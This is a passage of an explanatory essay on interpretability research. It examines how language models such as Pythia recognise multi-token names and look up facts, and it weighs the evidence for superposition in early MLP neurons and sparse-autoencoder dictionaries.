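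The 23% figure also isn't evidence against neurons that recognize names. Suppose neurons in layer 2 detect "Michael Jordan" as the single-step account claims, and neurons in layer 5 then amplify the result. The amplifying neurons would lower the percentage even though layer 2 alone had joined the first and last names. So the test is mostly evidence against the claim that recognizing the name and writing the sport are a single step. The compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found could still recognize the name.

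### A neuron for baseball

One of the neurons that write the sport, neuron 6045 in layer 5 (L5N6045), was surprisingly easy to describe. It generally activates more strongly for baseball players than for other athletes, with an AUROC of 0.893.

Even an ideal lookup neuron might not do much better. Suppose the model maps each name to a random direction in its 2,560-dimensional residual stream, and a neuron's input weights are the sum of 500 baseball players' vectors. The overlaps between those vectors and any other athlete's vector add up to noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500/2560} \approx 0.44$, compared with a signal of 1. This gives an AUROC of about 0.945. Training could find better weights than a simple sum, but the real model must also handle many more names.

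L5N6045 also affects the model's answers by raising the score of "baseball" and lowering that of "football" through L16H20. Replacing the neuron's activation with the average raised the full model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the typical probability of the correct answer fell from about 85% to 75%. Setting the activation to zero raised the loss to 0.559, but that also removes the part of the activation shared by all athletes. The model still usually answers correctly without this neuron's information, so other neurons must supply much of it.

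The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal that is already in the residual stream, since its input weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456 with its output weights and 0.22 with the direction that raises "baseball" through L16H20. When the team removed these directions from the input weights, along with the one that raises baseball relative to the other sports, the AUROC fell only from 0.887 to 0.83. The neuron must therefore also use other information about the athletes, as a lookup neuron would.

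L5N6045 doesn't respond only to baseball. In news articles it activated on baseball and sometimes on other sports, such as cricket. On Wikipedia it also activated on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that "goalkeeping" makes sense for a neuron that suppresses American football, because the word indicates that the text is about soccer. That wouldn't explain "External Links", although the researchers note that the article might have been about baseball. They think the neuron is probably polysemantic but didn't study its other activations in detail.

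### Do the early layers scramble names?

The baseball neuron looks like part of a lookup stage, so the team also tested whether the layers before it act as a hash. In its pure form, the hypothesis is that these layers process every name the same way and store no facts. If so, a classifier trained on their output should do no better than guessing, and classifier accuracy should jump suddenly where the lookup begins.

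The team trained classifiers on 80% of the names and tested them on the other 20%, using ten random splits. Accuracy was already about 50% on the raw sum of the two name tokens, compared with 33% for guessing, and it rose fairly gradually through the layers, which rules out pure hashing. The increase was larger between layers 4 and 5, partly because of L5N6045, so the later layers may specialize in lookup to some extent.

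A pure hash should also respond equally to names the model has learned and names it hasn't. The team paired every athlete's first name with every surname and compared the real names with the mixed ones. MLP outputs were noticeably larger for the real names. Since both groups contain the same first names and surnames, most of this difference probably comes from the combinations. The difference appeared even in layer 1, the earliest Pythia MLP that can receive both parts of a name. We would expect this if some neurons there detect particular names, though the size of an output doesn't show how many neurons produce it.

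The most favourable evidence for hashing came from a test of linear structure. If a layer only added a response to the first name and a response to the surname, swapping the surnames of two athletes would not change the sum of its outputs. Let $M$ be the layer's output, and let $C$ and $D$ be two unrelated names that the model doesn't know:

$$\frac{\lVert M(\text{Michael Jordan}) + M(\text{Tim Duncan}) - M(\text{Michael Duncan}) - M(\text{Tim Jordan})\rVert}{\lVert M(\text{Michael Jordan}) + M(\text{Tim Duncan}) - M(C) - M(D)\rVert}$$

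This ratio is 0 for a linear layer and about 1 if the mixed names resemble the original pair no more than two unrelated names do.

| What the team measured | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Most MLP outputs in layers 2 to 6 | 60–70% |
| The same layers with shuffled weights and biases | 20–40% |
| Residual stream after layer 2 | about 30% |
| Residual stream after layer 6 | about 50% |

Any nonlinear layer breaks linear structure to some extent, but the comparison with shuffled weights shows that training made the layers separate names more than they would by chance. The ratio was also about the same when the team started from pairs of unknown names, as hashing predicts. But many other kinds of computation would also raise the ratio. For example, neurons that detect particular names respond to combinations by definition.

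A further experiment did not establish whether L5N6045 looks up individual athletes or merely amplifies a signal that baseball players share. The team removed from each athlete's vector everything in the space spanned by all the others, which took away about 60% of the dimensions. The neuron could still pick out baseball players from the remainder with an AUROC of about 0.6. Although this seemed to show lookup, amplifying a shared signal could give the same result. If every baseball player's vector is a shared "baseball" direction plus a lot of noise, the noisy vectors of the others don't exactly span that direction, so some of it survives the removal.

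Google DeepMind came to favour a partial version of hash and lookup, in which early layers mainly separate names but also store some information about the sport, and later layers strengthen that information. They admit that this version is extremely hard to falsify, because almost any multi-layer network that learns to classify names would fit it.

### Does memorization leave anything to find?

Nanda and colleagues concluded that they had mostly failed to explain the neurons. They write in their overview of the series that they essentially gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work by one person. They also describe the problem as underdetermined, meaning that many different accounts of the neurons could fit the data. Choosing one of three sports for each of 1,500 athletes takes only about 2,400 bits, while the five MLP layers have roughly 250 million weights, most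 of which must serve other purposes.

The fourth post gives a more fundamental reason for the failure. Google DeepMind distinguishes microfeatures, which describe a single example or a few closely related ones, from macrofeatures, which many examples share. "Is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature, and "first name is George" is a macrofeature. A network that generalizes has to compute relevant macrofeatures on the way to its answer, as an image classifier might detect edges, but a network that memorizes has no relevant macrofeatures to compute. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help you guess Donovan Mitchell's team, and knowing that an athlete is called George doesn't help you guess their sport, because many athletes with that name play different sports.

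One can always describe a neuron as a weighted list of examples, such as "3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge" and so on. The network's answer is then the sum of many such lists. In this invented example, a positive total means basketball and a negative one means baseball:

| Athlete | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Tim Duncan | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
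| Aaron Judge | 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| George Brett | −4 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The totals are all correct, but no threshold on any single neuron separates the two sports. The neurons have no meaning beyond their lists of numbers, and training only required the sums to be correct. The researchers argue that such a network can't be broken down into meaningful steps, except by writing out the entire table of names and sports.

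Real facts are rarely this arbitrary. Most English nouns form their plural by a rule, and only exceptions such as "children" need memorizing. Google DeepMind calls this mixture "memorisation with rules of thumb". The athlete task also has rules of thumb, since some surnames and the cultural origin of a name hint at the sport. A network might represent those hints in a recognizable way, but the exceptions would still require pure lookup.

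The argument gives good reason not to expect neurons for meaningful groups of athletes before the model has looked up the sport. L5N6045 is consistent with this, because "plays baseball" is the answer itself. But the argument doesn't rule out a readable code made of microfeatures, such as detectors for "social security" or "Michael Jordan". A network with one neuron per athlete would be easy to understand. So would the six-neuron code for 20 bigrams, because one can list the phrases that activate each neuron. Computing such microfeatures would also be useful to a language model, because many facts depend on the same name, and recognizing it once avoids combining its tokens again for every fact. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model does this with a few neurons or with dense sums like those in the table.

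The researchers also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels, where they knew all the data. These networks were no easier to interpret. The team left these experiments out of the fourth post. When the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan asked why, they said the results were uniformly negative.

### How researchers responded

In a reply to Nanda and colleagues, Chan agreed that there may be no good mechanistic account of how networks store facts. If the model hashes and looks up names, he wrote, there might in the worst case be no interesting features to recover. He hoped that the computations people most want to understand don't depend much on such memorization. If so, researchers could identify the circuits that use facts without explaining how the model retrieves them, which is close to what Nanda's team recommended.

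Chan thought a wide enough sparse autoencoder would probably find a feature for a common name like "Michael Jordan". He was less sure about canary strings, the random text that dataset makers insert to detect whether a model has trained on their data. Nanda and colleagues also expected autoencoders to find names and sports, but doubted this would explain the neurons. If features don't align with neurons, researchers may have to understand every neuron in a layer to know how the layer's weights turn one feature into another.

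Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, proposed retraining the five MLP layers on the same athletes with one athlete's sport altered, penalizing any unnecessary change, and seeing which weights moved. Repeating this for many athletes could show how widely the model spreads each fact. Nanda replied that training might leave the original fact in place and add a stronger one elsewhere that cancels it. The weights that moved would then show where a new fact is easiest to add rather than where the original was stored.

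In a review about a year after publication, Nanda called the results fairly negative and said the field should pursue other approaches, such as transcoders. He still considered the circuit analysis among the studies of factual recall he trusted most, though he admitted he was biased. He had seen little work that built on it.

### Explaining the weights instead

*Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) draws on the athlete study and tries to build a lookup whose weights are understood from the start. It trains a network to give one of two answers for each pair of an entity and a property.

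The toy model has a single layer, on the assumption that real models need several layers only to have enough neurons. The path-cutting experiment contradicted this assumption for MLP layers 2 to 6, though the toy model represents a later stage, at the final token of the prompt.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a formula for the weights of an MLP that stores any chosen set of facts. Storing $F$ facts takes parameters proportional to $F\log F$, which is the slowest possible growth rate because picking one of $F$ possible answers takes $\log_2 F$ bits per fact. The constructed MLPs also work inside a transformer, and swapping in a new one changes the facts. In Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), the constructed MLPs come within a factor of 6 to 10 of the capacity of trained ones. This gap suggests that trained MLPs store facts more efficiently, so the formula may not describe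 the weights of a model like Pythia.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes small transformers that store facts mainly in the embeddings of their subjects. The MLP acts as a general selector for whichever attribute is queried. When the researchers replaced all the facts and gave the subjects suitable new embeddings, the old MLP still achieved substantial accuracy without retraining. This can't be the whole explanation for "Michael Jordan", because the name has no embedding of its own. Early MLPs would first have to build a vector for it, and later layers could then select attributes from that vector.

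*Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, builds on the observation that changing a weight direction used for one memorized example hardly affects the average loss. If the change raises the loss by 5 on one example in 100,000, the average rises by only 0.00005. Changing a direction that many examples share affects the average much more. This difference makes it possible to separate memorized content from general computation in a trained model's weights and suppress it, but it doesn't explain how the weights encode any particular name.

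### Returning to neurons

Transcoders could give a simpler description of the lookup. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealized case in which an MLP combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into one feature, whose outgoing weights encode facts such as "plays basketball". Both steps could happen within a single MLP. This resembles single-step detokenization with features in place of neurons, but the Pythia experiments suggest that the actual process takes several layers.

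Arora and colleagues are more optimistic about explaining a model's computations with neurons. In Llama 3.1-8B, they found that about 200 neurons were nearly enough to make a verb agree with its subject when every other neuron was held at its average activation. They also used neurons to repeat a study of questions about state capitals that others had done with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, such as the state that a city is in, and changing their activations changed the answer.

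Two differences from the athlete study probably explain much of this success. Agreement follows a rule that applies to every sentence, so the same neurons can compute it each time, while each athlete's sport is a separate fact. Like L5N6045, a neuron for a state represents the result of a lookup, so finding it doesn't explain how the model recognized the city.

The entity cells that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B are better candidates for the recognition step. Activating one neuron recovered facts about 41 of 79 entities, and activating up to five raised this only to 42. Yona and colleagues suggest that such a neuron identifies the entity and gives access to facts stored elsewhere in the model. That would fit the nine-facts test and the evidence that several layers work together. However, they asked only two questions per entity, and their method ranks neurons individually, so it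 could miss a code spread across many neurons.

Some names in their list of neurons share a top neuron. The football club Atlético de Madrid has the same one as the city of Madrid, and suppressing it disrupts recall of both. Helen of Troy and Troy also share a top neuron. These neurons may mainly detect the last word, in which case the model needs others to tell the club from the city. But New Mexico and Mexico have different top neurons in different layers, so at least some of these neurons seem to depend on the whole name. Recording the Madrid neuron's activation on "Real Madrid", "Madrid", "Atlético de Madrid" and ordinary text would show how much it contributes to recognizing each name and whether it also responds to anything unrelated.

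## Could these findings arise without superposition?

A neuron can respond to unrelated phrases, and a phrase can activate several neurons, even in a layer with more neurons than features. Gurnee and colleagues therefore base their argument for superposition on two further premises. One is that there are more features than neurons. The other is that individual neurons are meaningful units, so training would tend to give each feature its own neuron if there were enough of them. If both are true, a shortage of neurons is a natural explanation for why features share them.

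The argument for superposition depends on two premises: features outnumber neurons, and neurons are meaningful units. If the first is false, there is no shortage of neurons to force features to share them. The sharing also needs no special explanation if neurons aren't meaningful units, because a feature that points in an arbitrary direction involves nearly every neuron in the layer.

### Counting the features

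None of the experiments examined more features than a single layer has neurons:

| Experiment | Features examined | Neurons in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Compound words in Pythia-1B | 21 | 8,192 |
| Athletes in Pythia-2.8B | 1,500 | 10,240 |

Each layer of Pythia-1B has enough neurons for each of the 21 compounds to have 390 of its own. Even the later dataset of 1,500 bigrams from FineWeb has far fewer bigrams than a layer has neurons.

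Gurnee and colleagues did not count features, but they consider it evident that models represent more features than they have neurons, because internet text has an extremely long tail of features and models respond appropriately to a great many compound words and facts. The Google DeepMind team did not count facts either, but they expected Pythia-2.8B to store more than 50,000, which is about the number of neurons in the five MLP layers they studied.

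A long tail of useful phrases also doesn't guarantee that a model represents them all. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained toy models to store 10,000 equally common features in fewer dimensions, with about 50 features active at a time. To count the features a model represents, they used the lengths $s_i$ of the features' vectors:

$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^4}$$

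If $k$ vectors have the same length and the rest are zero, $r$ equals $k$. In narrow models, some features have vectors of substantial length and the rest have vectors of almost zero length. The width needed to represent all the features grew roughly as $E\log(n/E)$, where $n$ is the number of features and $E$ is the average number active at once.

But $r$ was always larger than the number of dimensions, so even the models that dropped features stored the others in superposition. This supports the premise for storage, but not necessarily for computation. When trained with squared error, the 50-neuron network that had to apply ReLU to 100 features dropped half of the features, which left one neuron for each remaining feature. An early MLP layer might likewise compute features for only the most useful phrases.

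### What counts as one feature?

Thirteen neurons that are each on or off have 8,192 possible patterns, so each of 8,192 phrases can have its own. A later layer can detect any one of these phrases by adding the neurons that should be on, subtracting those that should be off, and applying a threshold. If each neuron has a meaning of its own, such as "a person's name" or "related to sport", it seems more natural to count 13 features and treat the phrases as combinations of them than to say that the neurons represent 8,192 features.

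The number of features also depends on the decoder used to read them. Shi and colleagues say features are in superposition when their directions overlap but a single decoder of a specified kind can still recover each one accurately enough. For example, one dimension with value $h$ can store two rare features with opposite signs. $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers one and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers the other, except when both are present. But a linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

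Counting every property a classifier can detect as a feature would give too many features. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to distinguish true from false statements, and accuracy rose until the probes used about 1,024 neurons, reaching 90% in the best layer. They suspect these probes detected confusion at an unexpected word, and they didn't conclude that the model has a feature for falsehood.

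There is a way to estimate the total without a complete list. Suppose a layer has $N$ neurons and $F$ phrases, each phrase uses $k$ neurons on average, and each neuron serves $r$ phrases on average. Counting the connections from either side gives the same number:

$$Fk = Nr \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{F}{N} = \frac{r}{k}$$

Phrases therefore outnumber neurons exactly when the average neuron serves more phrases than the average phrase uses neurons. In the six-neuron code, each neuron serves ten bigrams and each bigram uses three neurons, so there are 10/3 times as many bigrams as neurons. For a layer of 8,192 neurons:

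| Phrases each neuron serves | Neurons each phrase uses | Phrases in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | about 27,000 |
| 100 | 3 | about 273,000 |
| 10 | 50 | about 1,600 |
| 100 | 50 | about 16,000 |

If each neuron responds to ten phrases, the layer is in superposition when each phrase uses three neurons, but not when each uses 50. The probing results are compatible with either, since one to five neurons stood out for a compound but the top 50 all scored well. N111 responds to a huge variety of n-grams, but nobody has counted how many phrases a typical neuron responds to.

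Such a count would have to exclude accidental responses to mixtures such as "Michael Duncan", because including them would make superposition seem much more extensive than it is.

### Do features line up with neurons?

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether neurons are meaningful units by comparing them with random directions in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia-1B. They multiplied the activations by a random square matrix, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all 8,192 neurons. They then trained single-coordinate probes for the compounds on the neurons and on the mixtures, and compared the 50 best of each, averaging over five random matrices.

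The neurons were more predictive than arbitrary directions. Probes that could use several coordinates also generally had a lower loss when those coordinates were neurons. If the model represented phrases in arbitrary directions, neurons should have had no such advantage, so the result is evidence against the model using a rotated basis.

A rough calculation shows how large the advantage could be. Suppose 50 neurons each rise by 1 for a phrase, the other 8,142 don't respond, and all the neurons have equal, independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A random mixture adds up the 50 responses with random signs and sizes, so its typical signal is $\sqrt{50}$, while its noise is $\sqrt{8192}$:

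$$\frac{\sqrt{50}}{\sqrt{8192}} \approx 0.08$$

The best of 8,192 random mixtures would be about four times better than that, at roughly 0.3, but a single responsive neuron would score 1. Neurons therefore beat random mixtures whenever only a small part of the layer responds to the phrase.

The comparison can rule out a random rotation, but it can't distinguish shared neurons from dedicated ones, because the calculation gives the same answer whether the 50 neurons respond only to this phrase or to hundreds of others as well. It also doesn't show that training aligned the neurons with phrases. Even in an untrained layer, a few neurons will happen to respond strongly to both words of a compound, and a random rotation would dilute those responses too. Repeating the comparison on a Pythia model with random weights would show how much of the advantage comes from training.

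Gurnee and colleagues think their results understate the alignment, because the easy task also helped the random mixtures. The break in the probe's loss may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a phrase, but it doesn't rule out redundancy. The loss would also level off if the neurons were noisy copies of one another, because averaging them would eventually leave only the errors they share.

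Reading the examples that activate a neuron most strongly is a poorer test of alignment. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), cited by Shi and colleagues, found coherent patterns in the top examples for random directions about as often as in those for neurons. A neuron whose top examples seem to share a theme may therefore be no more meaningful than any other direction.

### Combinations of simpler features

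A feature can also need several neurons because it is a union or an intersection of simpler features. In Pythia-6.9B, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for different types of athlete. A probe for "athlete" would have to combine these neurons, and the way it improves as neurons are added could look like superposition.

They suggest checking which neurons activate together. If "athlete" is a union, each athlete should activate only the neuron for his or her sport. In superposition, one athlete should activate several neurons. The separate plots for the three "social security" neurons don't show how often the neurons activate together, but they do imply a minimum. If each neuron activates on at least 90% of the phrase's occurrences, all three must activate together on at least 70%. That would rule out a union in which each neuron responds to a different use of the phrase.

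Neurons that activate together could each represent a separate property, with the phrase identified by their intersection. For "living female soccer player", the neurons for all three properties would activate at once. Similarly, one neuron could respond to "social" as the previous word and another to "security" as the current word, so their summed activation would be highest for "social security". But each of the three neurons that Gurnee and colleagues plotted responded more strongly to the whole phrase than to either word paired with a different one. Their responses therefore don't fit this simple intersection, though they might fit a combination of broader topics.

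The best evidence against an intersection of properties is that the same neurons respond strongly to unrelated phrases. It is hard to think of a property that "prime factors" shares with "International Coven" but not with other phrases ending in "factors". However, people can miss what the contexts that activate a neuron have in common. When Gurnee and colleagues looked at the average response to each token, they found that most of the athlete neurons responded to a sport in general, and the one for ice hockey seemed to be about Canada.

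### Shared words

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that many neurons seem polysemantic only because they respond to a word with several meanings. A neuron that activates for a bank that lends money and for the bank of a river may just detect the word "bank". They compared MLP activations for four kinds of sentence pairs:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
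| **Same word** | "bank" for money, twice | "bank" for money and "bank" of a river |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

They then compared the overlap caused by a shared word with the overlap caused by a shared meaning. If $M$ is the average similarity for each kind of pair, their measure is

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

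A positive value means that a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning. The value was positive in all nine models tested, including three Pythia models and Llama-2-70B. In Llama-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. In GPT-2, the value fell from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers, so the effect was strongest in the early layers, where detokenization should occur.

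Among the GPT-2 neurons classified as polysemantic by standard measures, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated the same neuron shared a word. But every input in this dataset contained a word with several meanings, so the figure would probably be lower for ordinary text. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected one standard score for shared words, only 6.5 to 10.4% of the neurons were no longer classified as polysemantic. They call this a conservative estimate.

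The objection is weak for the compound-word neurons, because "prime factors" and "International Coven" share no word, and the probes used contrasts such as "national security" to exclude neurons that detect only one word. The measure also can't show how much superposition there is between unrelated phrases, because the formula treats the overlap between pairs with different words and different meanings as the baseline.

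Shared words matter when counting how many phrases a neuron responds to. Sixteen of N111's top 20 examples contain "Schönhe". These should count as one entry, even though they continue into different German words, because counting them separately would overstate the number of features in the layer.

### Copies and accidents

Several neurons might respond to "social security" because they are redundant copies. Shi and colleagues list redundancy, rotation and a shortage of neurons as rival explanations of polysemanticity, and note that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. Exact copies would respond to the same unrelated phrases, but the three neurons respond to different ones, so they could be at most partial copies.

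Neurons can also end up sharing features by accident. Shi and colleagues describe small models in which neurons become polysemantic even though there are enough of them for every feature. Suppose a layer assigns each of 1,000 phrases at random to one of its 8,192 neurons. The expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

$$\frac{1000 \times 999}{2 \times 8192} \approx 61$$

Some phrases would share neurons by chance even with eight times as many neurons as phrases. But the average neuron would respond to only 0.12 phrases, and the chance that a particular neuron responds to five or more would be about one in five million. If most neurons respond to many phrases that the model uses, chance can't explain it unless the layer represents a great many phrases or each phrase uses many neurons.

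Uneven activity within a layer could still mislead us. In OPT's early layers, many neurons never activate, so phrases could outnumber the active neurons even if the layer as a whole has more neurons than phrases. Probing also doesn't sample neurons at random, because it selects those that respond strongly to a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues partly addressed this by plotting neuron 0 of layer 1 in each model, but one neuron per model is too few to estimate an average.

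If features share neurons because there are too few neurons, adding more should reduce the sharing. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Kong and colleagues (2026), who split neurons into several with fewer connections each, while keeping the total number of nonzero weights fixed. On tasks made from logical functions, this reduced polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially where neurons had been serving many features. The same change improved some image classifiers. These results support the idea that crowding features into too few neurons hurts performance, though the tasks didn't involve combining words.

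Comparing Pythia models of different sizes is less informative. If both the smallest and the largest model share neurons between phrases, sharing could be unrelated to a shortage of neurons, or the larger model could be using its extra neurons for additional phrases. Training models of several widths on an artificial language with a fixed list of phrases would distinguish between these explanations.

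### Do later layers use the sum?

Without ablations of the compound-word neurons, it isn't clear that the model uses the three-neuron sum for "social security". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that probing gives limited insight into causes. The later ablations of neurons for baseball and Barack Obama didn't test compound words.

In one set of ablations, Gurnee and colleagues removed single neurons that predicted a person's sex or occupation, or whether the person was alive. They then gave the model a few worked examples and asked it to classify people by these properties. Removing one neuron had very little effect. The researchers suggest either that earlier layers had already computed the facts and these neurons only responded to them, or that other neurons compensated.

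A null result from ablating a single neuron is consistent with superposition, since a feature spread over many neurons should survive the loss of one, but it would also be expected if the neurons had nothing to do with the answer. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to ablate a growing set of neurons and check whether the model fails sooner than when random neurons of similar activity are ablated. Identifying the right set is difficult because a sparse probe can leave out neurons that carry the same information as those it selects.

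The weights offer another test. Let $a_j$ be the activations of the three neurons and $w_j$ their output weights. A neuron in a later layer with input weights $v$ receives from them, apart from normalization,

$$a_1(v\cdot w_1) + a_2(v\cdot w_2) + a_3(v\cdot w_3)$$

A later neuron responds to the sum of the three activations only if the three products $v \cdot w_j$ are similar. One could search the later layers for neurons with this property, then raise one activation and lower another by the same amount. If a neuron uses the sum, its response should hardly change. Raising all three activations in "social work" should make the model treat the phrase more like "social security".

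Ait Hou and Hwa ran a related test for single words. In GPT-2, they replaced groups of 142 neurons with their average activations at the word in question and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse.

| Neurons replaced | Change for meaning A | Change for meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Same response to both | −0.07 | +0.17 |
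| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing the neurons for meaning B clearly harmed predictions for that meaning more than for meaning A. The result for meaning A is less convincing, because removing random neurons changed perplexity by a similar amount in the opposite direction. The same design would work for groups of neurons that serve two compounds. Removing the neurons for one compound should harm predictions for the other by an amount that depends on how many neurons the two share.

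### More dictionary features than dimensions

Sparse autoencoders can find far more candidate features than anyone could probe for by hand. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on the residual stream in the middle of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

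| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Anthropic hasn't disclosed the width of the stream, but GPT-3's has 12,288 dimensions. At that width, the largest dictionary would have almost a thousand active features per dimension. Fewer than 300 were active on a typical token. Many of the dictionary's features were easy to interpret, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and changing their activations changed the model's output in the expected way. The Google DeepMind team considered earlier results of this kind strong evidence that superposition is the norm.

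These features are evidence about storage in the residual stream, not about computation by early neurons. The number of active features also grew with the size of the dictionary, so it is a poor count of what the model represents. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously check whether the features faithfully describe the model's computations.

A dictionary can also contain more interpretable features than dimensions when there is no superposition at all. Suppose a model represents "red" as (1, 0) and "triangle" as (0, 1), so that a red triangle is (1, 1). A dictionary can reconstruct this vector with the two original features, each with an activation of 1. Or it can add a third feature of length 1 that points halfway between them, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$:

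$$(1,1) = 1\cdot(1,0) + 1\cdot(0,1) = \sqrt{2}\cdot\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Training penalises autoencoders like Anthropic's for their total activation. Representing a red triangle takes a total activation of 2 with separate features for "red" and "triangle", but about 1.41 with a single feature for red triangles. Training therefore favours adding the single feature if red triangles are common enough. The dictionary then has three interpretable features in two dimensions, although the model has only two, at right angles to each other. Ten such properties can form 1,023 combinations.

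An autoencoder could learn a feature for "social security" in the same way, before any neuron has computed the AND.

Shi and colleagues describe a more stable way of counting. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a small language model into simple components, rather than its activations into features. When they varied the starting number of components from half to four times their usual number, about 6,500 to 7,000 remained in use each time, whereas the number of active transcoder features depended on dictionary size. A stable count is a better starting point for comparing features with neurons, though these components are parts of a computation and needn't correspond to phrases.

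### Dictionaries on models that have learned nothing

Another objection is that interpretable features may come from the text and the method, and would appear even in a model that has learned nothing. Training a dictionary on a transformer with random weights tests this. Shi and colleagues report such a test by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), using models that read chess moves. Dictionaries for the trained model scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries for a random one. The dictionaries for the trained model therefore found something that the model had learned.

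Phrases are a harder case because they are visible in the text. Even an untrained transformer has a different vector for each token, and its attention mixes these vectors. In the chess study, simple probes on a random model reached 0.89 for castling rights, which one can partly guess from the number and wording of the moves. A dictionary trained on a random language model might likewise contain features for common bigrams, so only features that appear in the trained model but not the random one would be evidence of detokenization.

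Korznikov and colleagues (2026) randomized the dictionary instead of the model. They trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These scored almost as well as fully trained autoencoders on several standard measures, although they were worse at controlling specific behaviour. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's directions match the model's own features.

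The same researchers built superposition into artificial data by using 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions, while a third type recovered 99.9%. So even when superposition is present, dictionaries can miss most of the features.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes superposition in large language models as still a hypothesis, partly because dictionaries can recover interpretable features even when there is no superposition. To test the hypothesis for early neurons, researchers would have to train dictionaries on the activations of those neurons and on those of an untrained copy of the model. They could then ablate the neurons behind each phrase that appears only in the trained model, and check whether more phrases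 depend on these neurons than there are neurons.
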